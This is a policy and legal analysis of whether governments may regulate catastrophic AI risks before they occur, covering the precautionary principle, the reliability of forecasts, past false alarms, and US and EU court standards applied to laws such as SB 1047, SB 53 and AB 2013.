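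The precautionary principle has mild and strong versions. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people in this debate would object to that. A strong version prohibits an activity until the people who want to do it show that it is safe. The spring 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to this with its "positive safety determination".

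Bullock (2026) rejects both the precautionary principle, in its strong version, and "permissionless innovation", under which the government only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Bullock and a co-author, recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while the government builds the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This is close to Collingridge's advice. This approach works only if the need becomes clear early enough, which is less likely for a danger that gives little warning.

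#### Sunstein's criticism and his narrower principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the strong version of the precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that it forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries risk. If a regulator delays a new drug, it protects patients from side effects but leaves them with the disease. Similarly, a government ban on Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have kept it from attackers, but also from the companies using it to repair their software.

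Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They worry most about vivid or recent dangers and pay little attention to probability. Both sides of the AI debate may do this. Supporters of regulation can easily picture a pandemic but may overlook many small delays in medical research, while opponents can easily picture a start-up closing because of a new law but may overlook an attack the law prevented.

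Sunstein still supported precaution against catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. He proposed that officials compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. He added that officials should still consider the cost and check whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. In later work he argued that governments should also be willing to pay to keep their options open when a harm may be irreversible.

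#### Objections to the narrower principle

Maximin ignores probability, which can lead to absurd choices. In the model above, the worst outcome without the strict law is a loss of $50 billion. With the law, it is $45.5 billion, made up of $40 billion of harm and $5.5 billion for the law and its entrenched mistake. Maximin therefore favors the law even if the chance of disaster is one in a million. At those odds, the law would prevent an average of $10,000 in harm at an expected cost of $2 billion. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection in 1975, pointing out that someone who followed maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way.

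Sunstein would reply that the rule applies only when nobody knows the odds. But people usually know something about the odds, even if only from an inconclusive trial like that of Hong and colleagues. If experts can agree only that p is between 2% and 30%, they have some knowledge but still cannot say whether p is above the break-even point of 20%. A principle that favors caution would at least settle such a case, but so would one that favors liberty, and the evidence does not show which principle to adopt.

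Maximin also helps little if every option could end in catastrophe. People who want faster AI development say that delay could lead to many deaths by slowing medical research, or leave defenders with worse tools than a hostile state has. If those outcomes are as bad as the ones a law would prevent, comparing worst cases gives no reason to prefer either option.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered some of these objections in 2006 by restricting maximin further, with conditions he adapted from John Rawls. In his version, maximin applies only when the possible catastrophe is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, the cautious option avoids the unacceptable outcome, and people care relatively little about what they give up by choosing it. A long ban on advanced AI fails the last condition for anyone who expects great benefits from the technology. A duty to report accidents requires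 giving up very little, but it cannot guarantee that a catastrophe will not happen.

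## How reliable are forecasts and early warnings as grounds for a law?

Gardiner's version of maximin applies only where nobody has reliable probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of AI catastrophes. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are mostly guesses. Gardiner would let this ignorance justify caution, but Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine and a forecaster's number alone does not give them one.

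### Where could a probability of catastrophe come from?

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons. Neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

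Forecasters can sometimes use a good theory in place of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable theory.

That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

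A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can be trusted on rare events because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, those events hardly affect the forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

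Most of the noise in that example comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 140,000 would be enough under the first rule, and about 1,400 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Researchers could collect that many questions about bank failures, but not about AI catastrophes. Skill at predicting bank failures may not carry over to predicting AI catastrophes.

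Forecasters can give useful odds on events without close precedents. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that such forecasts can be useful. But forecasters watching Ukraine had satellite photographs of troops, and Narayanan and Kapoor see almost no evidence of that kind about extinction from AI.

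A reader who commented on the essay made a better objection, that uncertainty also weakens the case against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That rule is reasonable for a ban, but it is a weaker argument against a duty to report accidents.

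*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to avoid relying on a precise estimate. It argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Taken literally, even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to an average of 30 million deaths in a population of 8 billion, so the danger deserves study whichever group's median we use. But the argument doesn't show which precautions would work.

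### Forecasts of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores, because they soon turn out right or wrong. Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a panel called LEAP to collect precise forecasts of this kind from experts.

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran contests from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability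 of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

The newsletter AI Digest collected more accurate forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected rapid AI progress and worried about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks but much too low on hacking.

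AI has made some advances much sooner than LEAP's experts expected. In one survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. They put the odds at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to a summary by Bazir. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems in September 2026 and that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another,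 the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

| Question | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
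| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 2025 | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 20% chance by 2030 | September 2026 |

A 20% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, and people remember surprising misses better than unsurprising successes. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey are stronger evidence of forecasters' reliability than individual misses are, because every question was scored, not only the striking ones.

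They also suggest that a government doesn't need brilliant forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. A state agency could therefore attempt the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom found missing from SB 1047. AI could help, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters.

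The data available for forecasting AI is poor, however. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of that data. Benchmarks change between versions, few records connect a model's abilities to the resources used to produce them, and much of the data comes from a few sources.

A forecast of test scores can also be correct but of little use for policy. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy.

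### What would the capability lead to?

The harm that follows from a capability is much harder to forecast, and forecasters have tried hardest in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. A TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists by April 2025.

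The danger had already grown fivefold by the experts' figures, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But later in 2025, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 other superforecasters and experts about a nearly identical epidemic, and the median answer was again 0.3%. Perhaps this group was more skeptical, or hadn't heard about o3's result. The first group may also have overestimated how much a test score matters. Whatever the reason for the difference, the 1.5% figure is weak support for a law.

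Parry and colleagues also asked their participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three central tasks, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters predicted 16%, which was closer than the virologists' 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate of that risk fell to 0.2%.

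The forecasts therefore erred in both directions. One group expected AI to pass the written test years later than it did, and the other greatly overestimated how much it would help novices.

The 2025 survey seems to suggest the opposite. Its participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of CBRN risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, so Epoch AI concludes that the participants underestimated uplift. But the question was about a company's rating, and a company may raise a rating because it cannot rule out a danger. GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI thinks met the standard for "high", was also newer than the models in the trial.

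OpenAI gave the best-known early warning about a language model in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning overstated the danger of GPT-2, but the broader concern about language models was reasonable, since criminals and propagandists now use better ones.

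*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert opinion to assess what AI test results imply about the risk of disaster. It estimates that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. These estimates are very uncertain, but they rest on specific assumptions that critics can dispute.

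### How often have precautions answered a false alarm?

Supporters of early laws often cite warnings that governments ignored, such as those about asbestos. A fair comparison also has to include warnings that governments acted on and that turned out to be wrong.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in four works. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

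| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Governments never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a corn disease, food irradiation and the 1976 swine flu. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

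Hansen and Tickner's method cannot support so broad a conclusion. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of their study for calling highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to 36 of 88, or 41%.

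Neither figure measures the share of precautionary laws that were mistakes, because the 88 cases were not drawn from a list of such laws. The definition also leaves out excessive rules against small but real risks, which many critics of regulation complain about. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classification is partly subjective and that it is even harder to judge whether a rule is excessive.

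The individual cases are more useful than the total. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and its timing fitted several theories about when epidemics return. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million to produce the vaccine. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the program led to some deaths.

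One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, partly because some officials feared that distribution would then take too long, as in 1957, when only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began. But the mistaken forecast led to deaths only because the government went beyond making the vaccine and injected people with it.

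### Gene splicing and encryption

Two other American cases show that the accuracy of a warning doesn't determine whether the rules based on it work well.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar, California, recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the suspected danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that prohibited a few kinds of experiment in the laboratories it funded and required special containment for others.

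Researchers then tested the fear by putting DNA from a tumor virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found much less danger than some had expected. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Congress had considered a law but never passed one, so the NIH could make these changes by itself.

The fears about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, were more accurate, but the rules worked less well. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition because it feared that hostile governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their communications. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher used a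 network of computers to find one by trial and error in eight days.

Meanwhile, programmers abroad wrote strong encryption, and anyone could copy it over the internet. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old weak versions. Criminals do use encryption to hide their activity today, as the government predicted, but its rules did little to stop them and left ordinary users less secure.

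Frontier AI resembles gene splicing in that a few laboratories do most of the work, some of their own researchers warned of the dangers, and experiments can partly test those warnings. But the NIH could impose conditions on gene-splicing research because it funded the work, while AI developers have private investors and strong competitors. Published model weights are more like encryption software, since copying them costs almost nothing and borders hardly limit their spread. The likeness is weaker before publication, because one programmer wrote the popular encryption program PGP in 1991, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. This gives a government more chance to act before copies spread.

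### From a forecast to a legal finding

Capability forecasts have been accurate enough to support a finding that a danger is "foreseeable", the word used in SB 53. If the trend and recent tests both suggest that models will soon be able to do something dangerous, a legislature can reasonably say so, especially since forecasters have more often predicted capabilities too late than too early. It should be less confident about the exact year.

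Forecasts of uplift are too weak to support a finding that harm is a "probable consequence" of releasing a model, which was the RAISE Act's original standard. Forecasts made before the trial by Hong and colleagues were about five times too high. Forecasts can still support a finding that the question is open and important enough to investigate.

Estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe are weaker still, and a cost-benefit test like the one the FRONTIER Act sets for its auditors depends heavily on them. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Suppose a law would prevent a tenth of the bioterrorism estimate's $100 billion in yearly harm, saving $10 billion a year. If the true risk were 200 times lower, the law would save only $50 million. A law that cost $1 billion a year would be worth passing only in the first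 case, but one that cost $10 million would be worth passing in both, so even a very poor estimate can justify a cheap law.

The economist Talbot Page made a similar argument about toxic chemicals in 1978. According to a National Academies report, he thought the standard of proof should depend on the consequences of being wrong. He argued that "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to act on when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit society would give up. The National Academies add that the case for such caution assumes that taking precautions means forgoing little benefit and creates no significant new risks. A reporting duty comes much closer to meeting those conditions than a ban.

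The wording of a finding also affects whether evidence can later disprove it. SB 1047's finding about novel threats was so hedged that it could never be shown false. Suppose a legislature instead found that models released by the end of 2028 will probably be able to coach a novice through making a known virus. A trial in 2029 could show that this was wrong, giving the next legislature a good reason to relax the law, as the NIH relaxed its rules after its experiments with mice.

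## Do courts allow regulation of harms that have not happened?

How closely a judge checks a legislature's findings about a danger depends on the standard of review, the test a court uses to decide how much justification a law needs. American courts barely examine the reasons for most business regulation, but they ask for evidence when a law burdens speech, and they hold an agency to the terms of the statute that gives it power. Courts in the European Union have their own doctrine of precaution. An AI law could therefore survive one test and fail another on the same evidence.

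### Ordinary business regulation

Courts apply rational-basis review, the lightest test, to most American regulation of companies. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal rule about small satellite television systems. An operator who put a dish on one roof and ran cables to neighboring buildings needed a local franchise, a kind of license, if the buildings had separate owners, but usually not if they had the same owner. A court of appeals could not think of a good reason for the difference and struck the rule down. The agency in charge of the rule could offer only a reason that a judge had suggested.

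The Supreme Court upheld the rule anyway, without a dissent. It held that such a law stands if any "reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it, and that Congress may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The justices supplied possible reasons themselves. For example, they suggested that the first operator on a block could add the next building for the price of some cable, and might then overcharge everyone. It did not matter whether Congress had thought of this. Justice Stevens agreed with the result, but in a separate opinion he called the test "tantamount to no review at all".

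SB 1047 would have passed this test easily in 2024, at least for duties such as securing computers and testing models. The Court also called the exact position of a legislative line "virtually unreviewable", so a developer could not have won by showing that the threshold of 10^26 operations covered harmless models and missed o1-mini. But passing is very weak evidence that a law is wise, because the Court accepts speculation out of a belief that elected legislators should make these choices, even when their evidence is poor.

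### Laws that burden speech

Courts examine laws that affect speech much more closely. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would otherwise drop the stations, and that the stations would then lose their audiences and decline or close. Because the law applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, the Court used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary.

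Four of the nine justices wrote that the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would actually reduce them. The government had not yet shown this, so the Court sent the case back for more evidence.

The lower court spent 18 months collecting evidence, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Broadcasting had not collapsed, and a dissenting judge in the lower court thought it never would. But the majority accepted Congress's prediction, because courts owe "substantial deference" to such predictions if Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. A harm can therefore be "real" in this sense before it happens.

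Congress had evidence for each step of its prediction. Cable companies served at least 60% of households and usually had no local competitor. Many had ties to channels that competed with the broadcasters, and some had already dropped local stations. Evidence also showed that dropped stations lost revenue. The burden was small, since 94.5% of cable systems did not have to drop any programming to make room for local stations.

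The Court went further in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distributors, partly because it feared China would use the app to collect data on Americans. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but unanimously upheld it. The justices thought Congress had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that China might collect the data, and they did not require proof that it had already done so.

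Legislators regulating AI can cite both cases, but they would need evidence for every step from a model's ability to a disaster. In 2026 they have good evidence that models can break into computers and that hostile states use them. They have less evidence that models could defeat well-defended networks, and no evidence of an AI attack as large as those the statutes describe. Courts may also defer less to a state legislature than to Congress, especially on national security.

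### Is an AI model speech?

The stricter tests apply only if a law regulates speech. A duty to test a model or protect it from theft regulates conduct, so rational-basis review should apply. A duty to publish the test results, however, compels speech. Restrictions on releasing the model are harder to classify as regulating speech or conduct.

The closest precedents concern ordinary software. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against the export licenses then required for encryption source code. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order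 against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the order concerned what the program did.

The reasoning in *Junger* fits model weights poorly, because nobody reads the weights to learn what their author thinks. But researchers do study published weights, so a developer could argue that publishing them shares knowledge. If a court agreed, *Corley* suggests that it would apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban aimed at what a model can do. The court would apply strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, if the ban were aimed at the opinions a model expresses.

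A company that only rents access to its model has a weaker claim that the weights are speech, since it keeps them secret. It could argue instead that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

### Compelled safety reports

Companies also have some right not to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the tests courts use for compelled disclosures. The least strict test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under this test, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The *Central Hudson* test, also for commercial speech, is a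 form of intermediate scrutiny under which a law must directly advance the government's interest and require no more than necessary. Strict scrutiny is the default outside commercial speech.

Since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices involving abortion, companies have argued more successfully that a disclosure is controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit still upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

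This is a problem for Casper and colleagues' argument that ignorance about AI is a good reason to require disclosure. If the law makes a company warn the public of a disputed danger, the dispute helps the company challenge that requirement in court. Requiring the company to publish the tests it ran and their results mostly avoids this problem, because the results are facts even if people disagree about what they mean.

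SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company could compare this with another California law, which made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement under strict scrutiny because it made businesses "opine on" harmful content. California could reply that SB 53 concerns product safety and lets each company describe its own methods. That reply is stronger for the framework and test results than for any conclusion about how much risk remains.

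### The lawsuits so far

The first major test concerns a simpler law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company says the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

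On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. His opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. Bernal leaned toward viewing the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it probably would. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also faulted the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company that wants a court to block a law therefore needs evidence, which opponents of AI laws often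 say legislators lack.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Swift (2026) describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. In xAI's comparison, the law demands something like the recipe for Coca-Cola, while its supporters compare the summary to a list of ingredients. The brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more transparency because large companies control the information about how their systems work. In late July 2026 the court had yet to rule.

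The ruling could affect much more than rules on training data. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could threaten all three, while a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably harm other laws less. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the California law, thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

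No lawsuit against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law appears to have been reported by early December 2026. One reason may be that the laws require little. xAI satisfies SB 53 with a short, general document, which costs less than a lawsuit. Companies would have a much better reason to sue over a law that required licenses or imposed bans.

xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination by automated systems. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the US Justice Department has intervened in that case. It concerns present harms, so it tests only indirectly whether a state may act against future ones.

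Some people want the courts to act where legislatures have not. On November 12, 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs usually face a harder test than legislatures. Congress can pass a law without an injured plaintiff, but plaintiffs in federal court must show an injury to themselves that is "actual or imminent". A possible catastrophe that threatens everyone equally is therefore a difficult basis for a federal suit, though state courts can be more flexible.

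### When is a law about risk too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this rule more strictly to criminal laws and restrictions on speech than to civil rules for businesses.

SB 1047's finding that AI might have "the potential" to create novel threats could not have been struck down for vagueness, since nobody can violate a finding. The same words would be much riskier in a prohibition. If a law banned the release of any model with "the potential for" mass casualties, it might cover almost any capable model, because someone could fine-tune the model, give it tools and misuse it. Developers could not tell which models were banned, and officials could use the law against companies they disliked.

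The Supreme Court struck down a similar phrase, "serious potential risk," in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The phrase appeared in a federal law that imposed longer sentences on people previously convicted of crimes that posed such a risk of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. But the Court accepted that a law can use a standard such as "substantial risk" when a court applies it to what a person actually did.

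The final SB 1047 was closer to that acceptable kind of law. It would have banned the release of a particular model if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of defined harms, with civil penalties for violations. A court could have examined the model, its safeguards and the developer's tests. If competent evaluators disagreed about the result, the developer would still have had a fair complaint, but it would have been about the difficulty of proving the risk rather than vagueness about what had to be proved.

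Examples also help a statute survive a vagueness challenge. In the AB 2013 case, Bernal admitted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but he thought the statute's list of twelve topics probably made it clear enough, even though the list was open-ended. He also refused to consider problems that xAI had not shown it faced. SB 1047's catch-all for harms "of comparable severity" might have survived for similar reasons, although it gave less guidance than AB 2013's detailed list.

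### What agencies must show

Congress often lets an agency write the detailed rules, which must stay within the statute. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years.

Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in high concentrations and that gasoline engines produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and nobody could isolate the harm done by gasoline. The manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof that their product alone caused actual harm.

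A three-judge panel agreed with the manufacturers and set aside the EPA's rules on lead in gasoline, but the full D.C. Circuit reversed that result by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The court held that "endanger means something less than actual harm". For example, a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The EPA could act on a "significant risk of harm", and could consider lead from gasoline together with lead from other sources. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) found "the entire gamut of judicial responses" to precaution among the judges' opinions.

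That last part of the holding bears on the dispute over marginal risk. An AI company might argue that its model adds almost no risk beyond what its rivals' models already create. Under a statute like the Clean Air Act, the regulator could answer that it may consider the models' combined effect. The Act also guarded against careless precaution by requiring the EPA, before banning an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous.

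Four years later, in the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down a precautionary rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, and OSHA reasoned that since nobody had identified a safe level, it should require the lowest level that industry could achieve. Four justices wrote that OSHA first had to find that exposure at the existing limit posed a "significant risk" and that the new limit would reduce it. A fifth voted against the rule because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power.

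The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the EPA had studied the evidence and found a significant risk, while OSHA had largely assumed one. The four justices in the Benzene case allowed an agency to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and did not require certainty or an exact probability. For example, they considered a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

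Catastrophic risks don't fit these illustrations well. The earlier estimate that AI might add 12,000 expected deaths a year from bioterrorism works out to a yearly risk of about one in 670,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people, which lies between the two illustrations. The total is large, but it comes mostly from a small chance of a very bad year. A statute on catastrophic AI risk should specify whether an agency must judge the danger to each person or to society as a whole.

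A statute should also define the level of risk required for regulation. The court in *Ethyl* gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of its statute, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Bullock makes a similar point about the draft Great American AI Act, which lets auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate but does not clearly let CAISI act if they are not. Bullock doubts that courts would let the agency fill that gap by itself.

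### Precaution in European law

EU law recognizes the precautionary principle, which the EU's courts apply to public health as well as the environment. The leading case on its limits is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Farmers had been adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it, pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and make related medicines useless. In 1998 the EU's member governments, acting through the Council, banned the additive, although an official scientific committee had advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health.

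Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, argued that nobody had shown that this had harmed people. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the EU's institutions may act before it is fully clear whether a risk is real and how serious it is. But they cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that no scientific evidence supports. The data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk.

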